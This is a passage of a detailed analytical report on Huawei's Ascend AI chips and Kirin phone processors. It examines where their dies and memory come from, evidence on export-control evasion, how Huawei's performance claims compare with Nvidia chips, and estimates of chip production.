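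TSMC and Samsung responded that they had complied with the restrictions, and SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 rules. These replies are compatible with the teardown, which can identify who made a memory stack but not who owned it before it reached Huawei. A supplier can truthfully deny selling to Huawei if someone else bought the parts, and the United States had no general ban on selling HBM to China until December 2024.

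#### When TSMC made the dies

The accounts conflict on this point. GMX cites TSMC as saying that the dies in the 910C came from wafers produced before September 2020, when TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. If so, Huawei could have bought the dies openly, without a breach or an intermediary.

GMX probably merges two events. TSMC openly made an earlier chip for Huawei, the original Ascend 910 of 2019. But GMX notes that the 910C contains two 910B dies, and it was the 910B die that matched Sophgo's order. GMX also quotes TSMC as saying, "Shipments and manufacturing of that chip have been halted since then." A halt in 2020 would make little sense if Sophgo received the chip later, but the statement fits October 2024, when TSMC cut Sophgo off. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) also refers to continued production at TSMC and to Huawei's "die banks", or stored dies.

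The most likely sequence is therefore that TSMC stopped supplying Huawei directly in September 2020, later made 910B dies on Sophgo's orders, and stopped that production in 2024. TSMC's wafer records could confirm the dates.

#### What a few samples prove

A single 910C with a TSMC die refutes the claim that every 910C is Chinese-made, but showing that SMIC made none of them would take far more evidence. Bloomberg Law limits its claim to foreign components in "at least some" of Huawei's processors.

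Suppose SMIC made the dies in a share s of all 910Cs, TSMC made the rest, and a laboratory picks n chips at random. Then

chance of finding only TSMC dies = (1 − s)ⁿ

If SMIC supplied half of the chips, three samples would all contain TSMC dies 12.5 percent of the time, so that result would not rule out a large SMIC share. Ten samples would all contain TSMC dies only 0.1 percent of the time, so that result would make an equal split very unlikely. Even then, SMIC's share could plausibly be as high as about 26 percent by the usual 5 percent standard.

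Laboratories don't pick their samples at random. Three chips from one dealer may come from the same batch, in which case they provide little more information than one. Chips that Huawei assembled after the teardown may contain a different mix of dies, because its stock from TSMC was running down.

### "Free of US-made components"

The strongest version of the claim about the Kirin 9050 Pro is a TechRadar headline of 15 September, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components* (Amir, 2026). The headline paraphrases Huawei, as do the narrower versions from the launch a week earlier. TechRepublic's *Huawei’s $3,000 Mate XT2 Takes Aim at Apple’s Foldable Plans* (2026) reports that Huawei described the chip's core components as "free from technologies restricted by the United States".

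凤凰网's *华为Mate XT2亮出全自研核心芯片，日媒称已摆脱美国限制* (2026) traces similar wording to Nikkei Asia, which called the Mate XT2 Huawei's first tri-fold phone with a core chip free from American supply restrictions. 凤凰网 explains that the claim mainly concerns the core chip's design and architecture. Huawei had not disclosed all the phone's suppliers, so 凤凰网 warns against concluding that the whole phone has no American parts. *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026), the launch report from state news agency Xinhua, makes no claim about American parts.

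Huawei manager Xu Songyu said at the company's October briefing that the Kirin 9050 series had gone into mass production with the support of China's semiconductor industry. That could be true even if much of the equipment used to make the chips was foreign. Without a direct quotation from Huawei, it is safest to treat the broader claim, "free of US-made components", as a journalist's wording.

24 Канал's *Huawei выпустила процессор Kirin без компонентов из США*, a Ukrainian article based on one by TechRadar, describes an earlier claim of this kind. Huawei representatives said in late 2019 that the Mate 30 Pro had no American parts, but journalists and independent researchers then found that this was wrong.

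A laboratory could test the claim about components quite well, because a phone processor's package has a limited number of parts and examiners could try to identify each one. They would still have to decide what "US-made" means. The American company Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, so a chip from one of those factories would have an American supplier but wouldn't be made in America. A Samsung memory chip would be consistent with "no American parts" but would show that the package isn't wholly Chinese.

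A claim about tools is much harder to test because a finished die doesn't show which company built the etching machine. The evidence has to come from purchase records, customs data or people who have worked in the factory. PhoneArena's *U.S. tech played a role in building Huawei's Kirin 9000s AP* reports that SMIC made Huawei's 2023 phone chip with machines it had bought from two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, before the rules changed in October 2022. 24 Канал reports the same of N+3 and adds lithography machines from ASML, but it is a weak source on N+3 because it wrongly states that TSMC owns the rights to the process. But to make the Kirin 9050 Pro without foreign machines, SMIC would have had to replace a whole production line of them in about three years, and there is no good evidence that it did.

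The distinction has legal consequences, because the foreign-produced direct product rule can cover a chip that doesn't contain a single American part.

### Samsung in one phone, CXMT in another

Two copies of the same phone can differ in whether their memory is domestic. Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung memory in the 12 GB version of the Kirin 9030 Pro. In the 16 GB versions from the Mate 80 Pro Max, they found Samsung memory in some packages and CXMT memory in others.

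Ahmad and Wagner identified the Samsung dies as part K4L2E165YD, which holds 12 gigabits. Each package has two stacks of four dies, for a total of 12 GB. Samsung makes this part on a process that has been in volume production since 2022, so it can't be left over from before the 2020 cut-off. Ahmad and Wagner treat it as current memory, but they did not establish how Huawei obtained it.

The CXMT package has the marking CXDD7JEDM and a date code for week 45 of 2025, in early November, a few weeks before the phone went on sale. Ahmad and Wagner checked the marking against X-ray scans of the dies, whose dimensions fit the known density of CXMT's G4 process, about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre. Each of the eight dies in the 16 GB package must hold 16 gigabits, so at that density it should measure roughly 53 mm². This is better evidence than the label alone, because someone who put a CXMT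 marking on another company's memory would also have to match the size of the dies.

Ahmad and Wagner consider G4 roughly equivalent to other manufacturers' "1z" generation, which is one generation behind the Samsung process. CXMT was therefore close enough to supply memory for the same flagship phone. Phone makers normally use two suppliers for one part, but someone who opened a single Pro Max could report either that Huawei had replaced its Korean memory or that it had failed to, depending on whose memory was in that phone. Too few packages have been examined to show what share of the phones has Chinese memory.

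### HiBL and HiZQ

Huawei uses its own names for the memory in its Ascend 950 chips, HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. Wccftech's *Huawei showcases its highly competitive AI chip roadmap* calls the technology "self-built", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. TrendForce reported in September 2026 that Huawei had still not disclosed where or how the memory was made.

The two products probably need different explanations. Epoch AI suspects that HiBL is closer to phone memory (LPDDR) than to HBM, and the specifications of the Atlas 350 card fit that. The card has seven-eighths of the roadmap's 128 GB of memory and 1.6 TB per second of bandwidth. If the full chip has eight equal modules and the card uses seven, each module holds 16 GB and moves 200 GB per second. A typical stack of HBM2E, the older memory in the 910C, also holds 16 GB but moves more than 400 GB per second.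 It would be odd for Huawei to develop a new HBM with half the speed of a 2020 product, unless low cost was the main aim.

Ordinary phone memory would be too slow for HiBL. A 64-bit LPDDR5X package running at the speed of the Samsung parts in the Kirin 9030 moves about 77 GB per second. HiBL would need a connection two to three times as wide, so it may be a custom module containing phone-type dies. CXMT already makes such dies in volume, so it is a plausible supplier.

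HiZQ is much harder to explain this way, because reaching 4 TB per second would take 20 modules as fast as HiBL's. It is more likely to be true HBM. One theory is that CXMT makes custom stacks for Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reports that CXMT planned to start mass production of HBM3 in 2026 and had reportedly sent HBM samples to Huawei. Tom's Hardware found the samples surprising because Huawei was supposed to be using its own memory. They would be less surprising if CXMT made the dies for HiZQ, but Huawei might equally have wanted them for a later chip.

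The CXMT theory is hard to reconcile with the amount of HBM Huawei would need. Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, wrote in late November that no Chinese manufacturer yet had HBM in volume, while Huawei was shipping its own without naming a source. Making the roughly 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would require a substantial supply of HBM. Either a Chinese factory has produced more than outsiders realise, some of the memory is foreign, or Huawei has made fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates.

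No public teardown had settled the question by then. A laboratory with a 950DT could look for the maker's letters on the memory dies and compare the dies' size and density with those of CXMT, Samsung and SK Hynix parts, as Ahmad and Wagner did for the Kirin. A laboratory with a 950PR could also check whether its modules have the vertical connections through the silicon that HBM uses.

Huawei will present a paper in February 2027 that may provide more detail about its designs. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that the design has twice the data-pin density of the memory Samsung and SK hynix currently mass-produce. Faisal (2026), in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins of Samsung*, gives the pin count as 4,096, compared with 2,048 in the HBM4 standard, and describes five bonded layers of silicon.

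Bandwidth depends on how fast each pin runs as well as on the number of pins. An HBM4 stack at the standard's 8 gigabits per second per pin moves about 2 TB per second. Huawei's design has twice as many pins, so it would need 4 gigabits per second per pin to match that, but the paper's title gives no speed. The title also doesn't identify the factory that made the memory layers or show that this is the memory in the 950DT.

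### Customers who find their own memory

In November 2026, The Information reported that Huawei had told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Stan (2026), *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*. Chinese manufacturers could not make enough HBM, and Huawei asked some customers to obtain it themselves.

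The report describes one smuggling route. American rules ban exports of HBM on its own to China, but the limits on a package with a processor depend on the processor's performance. One smuggler runs a design firm whose processors are too weak for data centres. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach HBM to these processors, and the packages go to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers carry them into mainland China, where workshops heat them until the solder softens, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp. A Shenzhen broker put the price of one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier.

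The Information spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and people who know Huawei's supply chain, but it could not establish the scale of the trade. Stan cites TechRadar's criticism that the report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and includes no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. Samsung and SK Hynix said they comply with export rules. The account is plausible given the shortage, and TrendForce also reports that Chinese chipmakers buy HBM on the grey market at several times the price outside China. The Information's account is still much weaker evidence than a memory die that a laboratory has examined and identified as foreign.

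The 960DT isn't due until 2027, so examiners can't yet check what is inside it. When they can, they will need to know who supplied the memory for each sample, since one customer's chips may contain salvaged Korean stacks and another's may contain stacks that Huawei provided. Salvage may also leave physical traces, such as a second layer of solder under the memory or heat damage to a stack.

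## Performance claims

Customers can measure how fast an Ascend chip runs even if they can't find out who made its memory. Few outsiders have taken such measurements, and most published comparisons with Nvidia are based on specifications.

Peak throughput is the largest number of operations per second that a chip could theoretically perform in a stated number format. Delivered throughput is the rate at which it completes work on a real task. For a language model, the usual unit is tokens per second, where a token is a word or part of a word. A system of many chips usually delivers less than the combined throughput its chips would achieve separately. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* attributes such losses to network delays, hardware failures and uneven workloads.

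Nvidia's H20, a chip it weakened for the Chinese market, shows how far apart the figures can be. Nvidia gives its peak as 296 trillion operations per second in FP8, so a server with eight H20s has a peak of about 2.4 quadrillion. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports tests of the model DeepSeek-R1 in which each server handled 16,500 tokens per second when reading prompts and 5,700 when generating text. R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and each parameter needs a multiplication and an addition, which makes 74 billion operations per token:

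reading: 16,500 × 74 billion ≈ 1.2 quadrillion per second

generating: 5,700 × 74 billion ≈ 0.4 quadrillion per second

The server therefore delivered about 52 percent of its peak when processing input and 18 percent when generating output. The true shares are somewhat higher because this count leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another.

### Number formats and memory

BF16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in 8 and FP4 in 4. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits and less memory, so a chip's peak speed roughly doubles each time the length halves. Huawei's roadmap lists the Ascend 950 at 1 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) in FP8 and 2 in FP4. A peak figure is therefore close to meaningless unless the format is stated. Shorter formats are also less precise. Four bits can represent at most 16 different values, so engineers have to scale small groups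 of numbers separately to keep a model accurate, and some calculations still need a longer format.

Reading a prompt and generating text make different demands on memory. When reading (prefill), the chip has the whole prompt and can process thousands of tokens together, so it fetches each weight (a parameter of the model) from memory once and uses it for all of them. When generating (decode), each token depends on the one before, so a chip with a single user must fetch the weights again for each token. A chip serving many users at once can use each fetched weight for all of them. But it must read each user's cache of intermediate results from the conversation separately, and long conversations have large caches.

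Huawei designed the two versions of the Ascend 950 around this difference. The 950PR, with its slower memory, is meant for prefill, and the 950DT for decode and training.

### The Atlas 350 against the H20

When Huawei launched the Atlas 350 card in March 2026, it claimed that the card's 1.56 petaflops in FP4 was 2.87 times the performance of the H20. TrendForce cites a South China Morning Post report that attributes a figure of 2.8 to Zhang Dixuan, head of Huawei's Ascend business. Tom's Hardware objected that nobody could verify the ratio because the H20 does not natively support FP4.

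The claim implies a speed for the H20:

1.56 ÷ 2.87 ≈ 0.54 petaflops

Nvidia publishes no such figure. Its peaks for the H20 are 0.148 petaflops in BF16 and 0.296 in FP8.

| Speed assumed for the H20 | Petaflops | Atlas 350's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak | 0.148 | 10.5 times |
| FP8 peak | 0.296 | 5.3 times |
| Twice the FP8 peak, as an imaginary FP4 | 0.592 | 2.6 times |
| Implied by Huawei's claim | 0.544 | 2.87 times |

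Huawei could have advertised a much bigger number by dividing its FP4 peak by the H20's FP8 peak. It may have compared the two chips in the same format instead. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, lists an FP8 peak of 804 trillion operations per second for a 950DT card whose FP4 peak is the same as the Atlas 350's. Dividing 804 by the H20's 296 gives 2.7, which is close to Huawei's ratio but doesn't match it.

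The ratio could also come from a timed task. An H20 can store a model in FP4 and convert the numbers to FP8 before multiplying them, which saves memory but can't raise its speed above 0.296 petaflops. If the H20 ran at that limit, the Atlas 350 would have needed to deliver 0.85 petaflops, 54 percent of its peak, which is plausible for a task with a lot of arithmetic. Either way, 2.87 can't be a ratio of two FP4 peaks, because the H20 has no FP4 peak.

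#### Operations per byte

The Atlas 350's memory moves 1.4 TB per second. To reach its FP4 peak, the card has to do a lot of arithmetic with each byte it fetches:

1,560 trillion operations ÷ 1.4 trillion bytes ≈ 1,114 operations per byte

One byte holds two FP4 weights, and each weight needs two operations per token, so each byte supports four operations per token. The card must therefore process about 279 tokens together to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. A 4,000-token prompt well exceeds that number. Generating one token at a time for a single user allows only four operations per byte, which limits the card to 5.6 trillion operations per second, or 0.4 percent of its peak.

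The H20's bandwidth is 4 TB per second, 2.86 times the Atlas 350's, which is almost the exact reverse of Huawei's claim. A simple model shows how the comparison changes if both chips store the weights in FP4, the H20 calculates in FP8, and nothing else slows them down.

| Tokens processed together | Atlas 350's speed relative to the H20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 times |
| 53 | Equal |
| 152 | 2.87 times |
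| 279 or more | 5.3 times |

Real models complicate this, especially those that use different weights for different tokens. But the Atlas 350 could honestly be called a third as fast as the H20 or five times as fast, depending on the task. Huawei sells it mainly for prefill, where it compares best with the H20. TrendForce relays only one task-level figure, a more modest claim that the Atlas 350 is up to 60 percent faster than the H20 at multimodal generation, which can include images and video. The Atlas 350 is also rated at 600 watts, 200 more than the H20.

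### H100-equivalents

Analysts often convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak throughput. Epoch AI divides a chip's FP8 peak by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. At 1,000 trillion operations per second in FP8, an Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The older Ascend 910C can't calculate in FP8, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit peak by the H100's 16-bit peak instead.

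The gap looks wider against Nvidia's newer B300, which has a peak of 13.5 petaflops in FP4, 6.75 times the Ascend 950's 2. Nvidia's lead is smaller in memory bandwidth, where the B300 has 8 TB per second and the 950DT has 4. Epoch AI finds the two chips tied in bandwidth per dollar, assuming prices of $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT. At the 950DT's leaked price of about $37,000, Nvidia would be well ahead on that measure too.

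The H100-equivalent leaves out memory, the network between chips, and software. The 950PR and 950DT get the same score, although the 950DT has two and a half times the memory bandwidth. Epoch AI cites measurements in which Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system delivered 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228, nearly five times as many, with another, at similar speeds for each user. Huawei's software, CANN, is less mature than Nvidia's, so Epoch AI thinks H100-equivalents probably overstate the Ascend line's performance at present.

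Even peak performance depends on which Ascend 950 a customer has. Using 钛媒体's figure of 804 trillion operations per second, a 950DT card would count as 0.41 of an H100 instead of 0.51. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found many variants of the 950PR and 950DT with different core counts and amounts of memory. They think Huawei sorts its dies and memory stacks by quality and pairs the weaker ones, though some variants may exist only for testing.

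Shan and Patel tested a real 950PR with 28 cores for matrix arithmetic and the full 128 GB of memory promised on the roadmap. They timed how long each core took to read from different parts of the memory. The cores fell into two groups, as one would expect from a chip with two compute dies. Tests like this let outsiders check some of a chip's structure without cutting it open.

A headline can present a calculation as a test result. In July 2026, the headline of 快科技's *Kimi K3也为国产AI芯片优化* (2026) said that the 950DT had surpassed the B300. The article explains that a social media user abroad had calculated tokens per watt for the Chinese model Kimi K3 from the chips' specifications. Nobody had run the model on a 950DT for the comparison.

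### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, the 384 Ascend 910Cs in a CloudMatrix have a combined peak of 300 petaflops in BF16, almost double that of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Each Ascend has a third of the performance of an Nvidia chip, but the Huawei system has more than five times as many chips. It also has 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

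These totals add up the chips' specifications. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo et al., 2025) reports figures for delivered performance. Zuo and colleagues work for Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that sells access to AI models, so the paper is a detailed disclosure by the manufacturer and a partner rather than an outside test.

Zuo and colleagues divided the chips into separate groups for prefill and decode, with a shared store for caches, so an operator can enlarge any of the three without changing the others. They tested DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many smaller networks, called experts. For decode, they spread the experts over 320 dies, or 160 chips. They stored the numbers as 8-bit integers, which the 910C can handle, and reported that the model stayed accurate.

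Each chip processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second. During decoding, it generated 1,943 tokens per second, with less than 50 milliseconds between tokens for each user. When the limit was 15 milliseconds, throughput fell to 538 tokens per second. A supplier that quotes only the largest number leaves out how long users had to wait.

At 74 billion operations per token, the 910C delivered roughly a third of its 8-bit peak in prefill and a tenth in decode, while LMSYS's H20s delivered a larger share of theirs. Dividing LMSYS's results by eight gives about 2,060 tokens per second for each H20 in prefill and 710 in decode. A 910C therefore did about three times as much work as an H20 on the same model, although its peak is about five times as high. The two teams used different software and conditions, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that the 910C's advantage in practice is smaller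 than the difference in peak performance.

### The 8,192-chip SuperPoD

In a CloudMatrix, any chip can send data to any other at up to about 0.4 TB per second, even when all the chips are sending at once. Epoch AI says Huawei can't maintain this across the 8,192 chips of the full Atlas 950 SuperPoD. The SuperPoD has 64 chips in each rack and 16 racks in each group of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches connects eight such groups.

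Huawei advertises 2 TB per second of network bandwidth per chip, which probably means 1 TB per second in each direction. That is how fast a chip can send data into the network. Data for a neighbouring chip travels a short path, but data for a chip in another group shares links with other traffic and may be delayed. Each chip in Nvidia's 72-chip rack has a similar 0.9 TB per second each way and can use all of it to reach any other chip in the rack. Beyond the rack, the speed drops to 0.1 TB per second.

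Huawei publishes neither the SuperPoD's bisection bandwidth nor its pairwise bandwidth (the data rate between any two chips), so outsiders can't tell how much the connections between groups of chips slow the system down. A slow connection between groups would slow some workloads less than others. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, exchange many small messages, so how quickly a chip can send and receive them may matter more than the bandwidth of each link.

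The 1,024-chip version now in service is the size of one group. It presumably doesn't need the switches between groups, so good results on it would be weak evidence of how well the 8,192-chip design works.

Huawei gave a training speed for the full system, which 快科技 reports as 4.91 million tokens per second, 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system. But the new system has 21 times as many chips, so each Ascend 950 would process about 600 tokens per second, compared with 750 for each of the older chips. The lower speed per chip may come from the 950's smaller dies, network losses, or both. Huawei published the figure more than a year before any system of that size was due to enter service, so it must be a projection.

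### DeepSeek on Ascend

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has provided both the best-known failure of Huawei's Ascend chips and the most useful evidence of what they can do. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

The failure occurred in training, which is harder on a system than serving users. Training can require thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, and one faulty chip or slow link can hold up all the others. When an operator is only serving users, it can send requests to another server if one breaks down.

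Serving has gone much better. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report that DeepSeek used Huawei hardware for part of its official service from the day it released V4 in April 2026. By their account, only Nvidia's and Huawei's software supported the model properly that day, and AMD's barely worked. They also studied a recording of a 950DT, which showed Huawei overlapping communication with calculation to save time. This was good evidence that the software worked, but it didn't show how the chip compared with Nvidia's. They promised a comparison with the H200 and B200 under identical test conditions.

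#### The 950DT against the B200

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950, according to *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026). The code also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and DeepSeek included charts comparing the 950DT with the B200. A pseudonymous contributor to 钛媒体 read approximate values off those charts.

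In prefill, the Ascend 950DT processed 29,900 to 31,900 tokens per second, about 37 percent of the B200's speed. Its FP8 peak is 18 percent of the B200's, so it used about twice as large a share of its arithmetic capacity as the B200 did. The decode tests used 64 cards of each type, with the same model settings and a context of about 130,000 tokens. The speeds per user here are the total speeds divided by the number of users.

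| Users per card | 950DT, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | 950DT as share of B200 | Speed per user, 950DT and B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% | 338 and 363 |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% | 294 and 350 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% | 213 and 328 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% | 131 and 280 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% | 71 and 186 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% | 39 and 108 |

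With 8 users per card, the two chips perform almost equally. The 950DT has half the B200's bandwidth and less than a fifth of its arithmetic throughput, so neither bandwidth nor arithmetic can have been the main limit on the B200 in that test. Both chips were probably spending much of their time on something else, such as waiting for messages from other cards. With more users, the B200 has enough work to outperform the 950DT.

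The most favourable figure, 93 percent, is also the least relevant, because few companies could afford to dedicate a card to only eight users. DeepSeek's live service generated about 138 tokens per second for each user in a two-hour sample on 1 December. The 950DT reaches roughly that speed with 64 users per card, so 钛媒体 treats 47 percent as the realistic comparison.

That comparison still overstates Huawei's relative performance, because the B200's 64 users each get their text more than twice as fast. A company choosing between the chips would want to know how much each can produce at the same speed per user. Interpolating between the table's rows, at 138 tokens per second per user, gives a total of about 8,300 tokens per second for the 950DT and about 26,000 for the B200. The 950DT therefore produces about a third as much as the B200, which is much better than the ratio of peaks suggests.

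DeepSeek knows both chips well and has released code that others can run. However, it worked closely with Huawei, which provided technical support for the release. Faisal notes that the public code lacks DeepSeek's cache system and its method of balancing work between groups of chips, so outsiders can't use it to reproduce the live service. Someone with both chips could repeat the chip tests, which would be more valuable than another set of figures from the live service.

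In live use, prompts averaged 98,000 tokens, and the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, against 205 on an unnamed rival system. These figures are easy to misread because the wait partly measures how well DeepSeek's cache works. Eight 950DTs working at the measured prefill speed would read only about 70,000 tokens in 277 milliseconds, so most of each prompt must have come from a cache, probably because users were continuing earlier conversations.

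### MiniMax's M4

MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, made a bolder claim in the same week. 东方财富网's *MiniMax发布3T级开源旗舰M4 已在国产芯片超节点上推理部署* (2026) reports that MiniMax's new M4 model generated 1,589 tokens per second on each 950DT, with every user getting 100 tokens per second. The article describes this as three times the throughput of Nvidia's GB300 running a different model, Kimi K3.1. Downing's *Huawei’s Ascend 950DT reportedly matches Nvidia GB300 decode speeds on MiniMax M4* (2026) describes the 950DT as matching rival models on the GB300, so accounts differ on what MiniMax's comparison showed.

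The comparison changes the chip and the model at the same time. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reports that MiniMax designed M4 to need less high-bandwidth memory by keeping much of the cache on solid-state drives and only frequently used data in the accelerator's memory. MiniMax's founder says in the state-run Global Times that only about 0.2 percent of the data enters the model's attention calculations (Chi and Xu, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, 2026). He also credits the redesign with a 55-fold gain in efficiency in two months, far more than a new chip could provide.

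DeepSeek's tests show how much a chip's throughput depends on the model it runs. At 100 tokens per second per user, the 950DT produced almost 9,000 tokens per second with DeepSeek's model, more than five times as many as with M4. M4 is a very large model that has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token.

MiniMax's result is good evidence that a carefully designed large model can run well on Ascend chips, but weak evidence about the 950DT's speed relative to the GB300. It also isn't independent of Huawei. At a MiniMax event, a Huawei engineer described the two companies' close cooperation. Running M4 on both chips would settle how their speeds compare. Outsiders may soon be able to do this, since MiniMax plans to release the model's weights after finishing safety evaluations.

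### Academic tests and common benchmarks

Researchers have begun to publish benchmarks for Ascend chips, but the recent ones mostly test how well AI can write code for them. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Huawei researchers, presents 53 programming tasks for the older Ascend 910B2. It compares each program's speed with that of a standard version and with the hardware's theoretical limit, so the scores don't show how Ascend compares with Nvidia. The benchmark also doesn't yet cover FP8 or FP4, the formats in which Huawei makes its biggest claims for the 950.

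*AscendGYM* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, has AI systems improve existing Ascend programs taken from real workloads. On the first 17 tasks, about 70 percent of the combinations of model and coding tool achieved an average speed-up of less than 1.2 times. This could mean the programs were already efficient or the AI systems weren't good enough to improve them. The speed-ups don't show how close the chips came to their peak performance.

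Standard benchmarks would be more useful, because all participants follow the same rules. The best known is MLPerf, run by an industry consortium. The Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology submitted training results for the original Ascend 910 in 2020. However, TSMC made that chip, and it is several versions behind the 950. DeepSeek's and MiniMax's figures for the 950DT do not come from MLPerf.

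SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public benchmark that measures how many tokens per second each chip generates at a fixed speed per user. Its *AI Inference Overview*, with results up to 22 July 2026, covers four Nvidia systems and AMD's MI355X but no Ascend chip. MiniMax's comparison took its GB300 figures from SemiAnalysis and its Ascend figure from a test outside the benchmark.

Anyone with access to the hardware can already attempt a fairer test. SGLang's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, a guide from the developers of a widely used serving program, gives complete settings for running the model of that name on 8 or 16 of Huawei's previous-generation cards. It fixes the prompt at about 8,000 tokens, the answer at about 1,000 and the time per token at 50 milliseconds. A tester could rent Nvidia chips, apply the same limits and compare the results.

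## How many chips are produced

China's supply of AI computing power depends on how many chips Huawei makes and how fast each one runs. Huawei doesn't publish a production total. Outside estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 chips to more than 800,000, partly because they count different things as "chips".

### From wafers to installed chips

A production figure may count wafers started (those that enter the production line in a given period), good dies, packaged chips with their memory attached, chips shipped to customers, or chips installed in data centres.

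A wafer produces far fewer finished chips than the number of dies that fit on it. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, each estimated at 665 mm², and a standard 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 80 whole dies of that size. If 26 percent of the dies and 80 percent of the packages work, 1,000 wafers produce about 8,500 chips.

| Stage | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Wafers started | 1,000 |
| Dies printed | 80,000 |
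| Good dies | 21,000 |
| Pairs of good dies | 10,600 |
| Working packaged chips | 8,500 |

Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80 percent, and the die yield of 26 percent is based on an assumed defect density.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can limit how many chips are finished. Each 910C needs eight 16 GB stacks of HBM, and dies without memory stay in storage. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year but could have made 1,175,000 with enough HBM for all its dies.

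The stages also fall in different months. Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a memory wafer to the finished chip, so a wafer started in September counts towards the next year's chips. The first Ascend 950DT cluster began operating only in mid-November 2026, so many of the 950DTs that Huawei makes in 2026 will probably reach data centres in 2027.

Huawei says it has deployed 1,000 SuperPoDs, which gives a rough minimum for the number of chips installed. If these are the 384-chip version, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs, compared with about 115,000 in the 300 systems Huawei reported a year earlier. The total should be higher because Huawei also sells 910Cs in smaller servers, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the number of SuperPoDs.

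### Dies mistaken for chips

In late 2025, Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported that Huawei planned about 600,000 910Cs for 2026 and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in total, including dies it already had in stock. The 910Cs would use 1.2 million of these. The other 400,000 would be enough for 400,000 single-die 910Bs or 200,000 of the newer, two-die 950s. The plan therefore amounted to between 800,000 and 1 million chips.

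*invezz news on Huawei*, a post by DanX on the SemiWiki forum, gives Huawei's target as "1.6 million Ascend AI chips", but the target was 1.6 million dies. The mistake is hard to spot because later estimates put Huawei's actual output for 2026 at about 1.5 million chips, which seems to confirm the post's figure. However, every chip in that estimate has two dies, so 1.5 million chips would need 3 million dies, almost twice as many as Huawei had planned.

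A second figure of 1.6 million comes from Patel and colleagues, who calculated that China's stockpile of 13 million HBM stacks was enough for that many 910Cs, at eight stacks each. The news site Forkast conflates the two figures, describing a ceiling of 1.6 million dies derived from 13 million HBM stacks.

Specialists also make unit errors. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month", but at 80 dies per wafer, they would produce at most 1.6 million working dies. 3DTested, a hardware site that relays the SemiAnalysis research, instead gives several million chips a year. That is much more plausible, because a 26 percent yield would give about 5.1 million good dies a year, enough for 2.5 million 910Cs before packaging losses.

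### Why smaller dies help

The simple yield formula, e^(−D × A), is the chance that a die of area A has no fatal defects when the defect density is D. SMIC doesn't publish its defect density. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the formula gives

910C die, 6.65 cm²: e^(−1.33) ≈ 26 percent

950 die, 4 cm²: e^(−0.8) ≈ 45 percent

A smaller die has a second advantage, which is that more of them fit on a wafer.

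| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Good dies per wafer | 21 | 64 |
| Two-die chips per wafer | 11 | 32 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 8.4 | 16.3 |

Huawei gets three times as many chips from a wafer by using the smaller die, but each chip is weaker. Computing power per wafer, measured in H100-equivalents, roughly doubles. If every die worked, the gain would be only about 14 percent, so most of it comes from higher yield, the share of dies that work.

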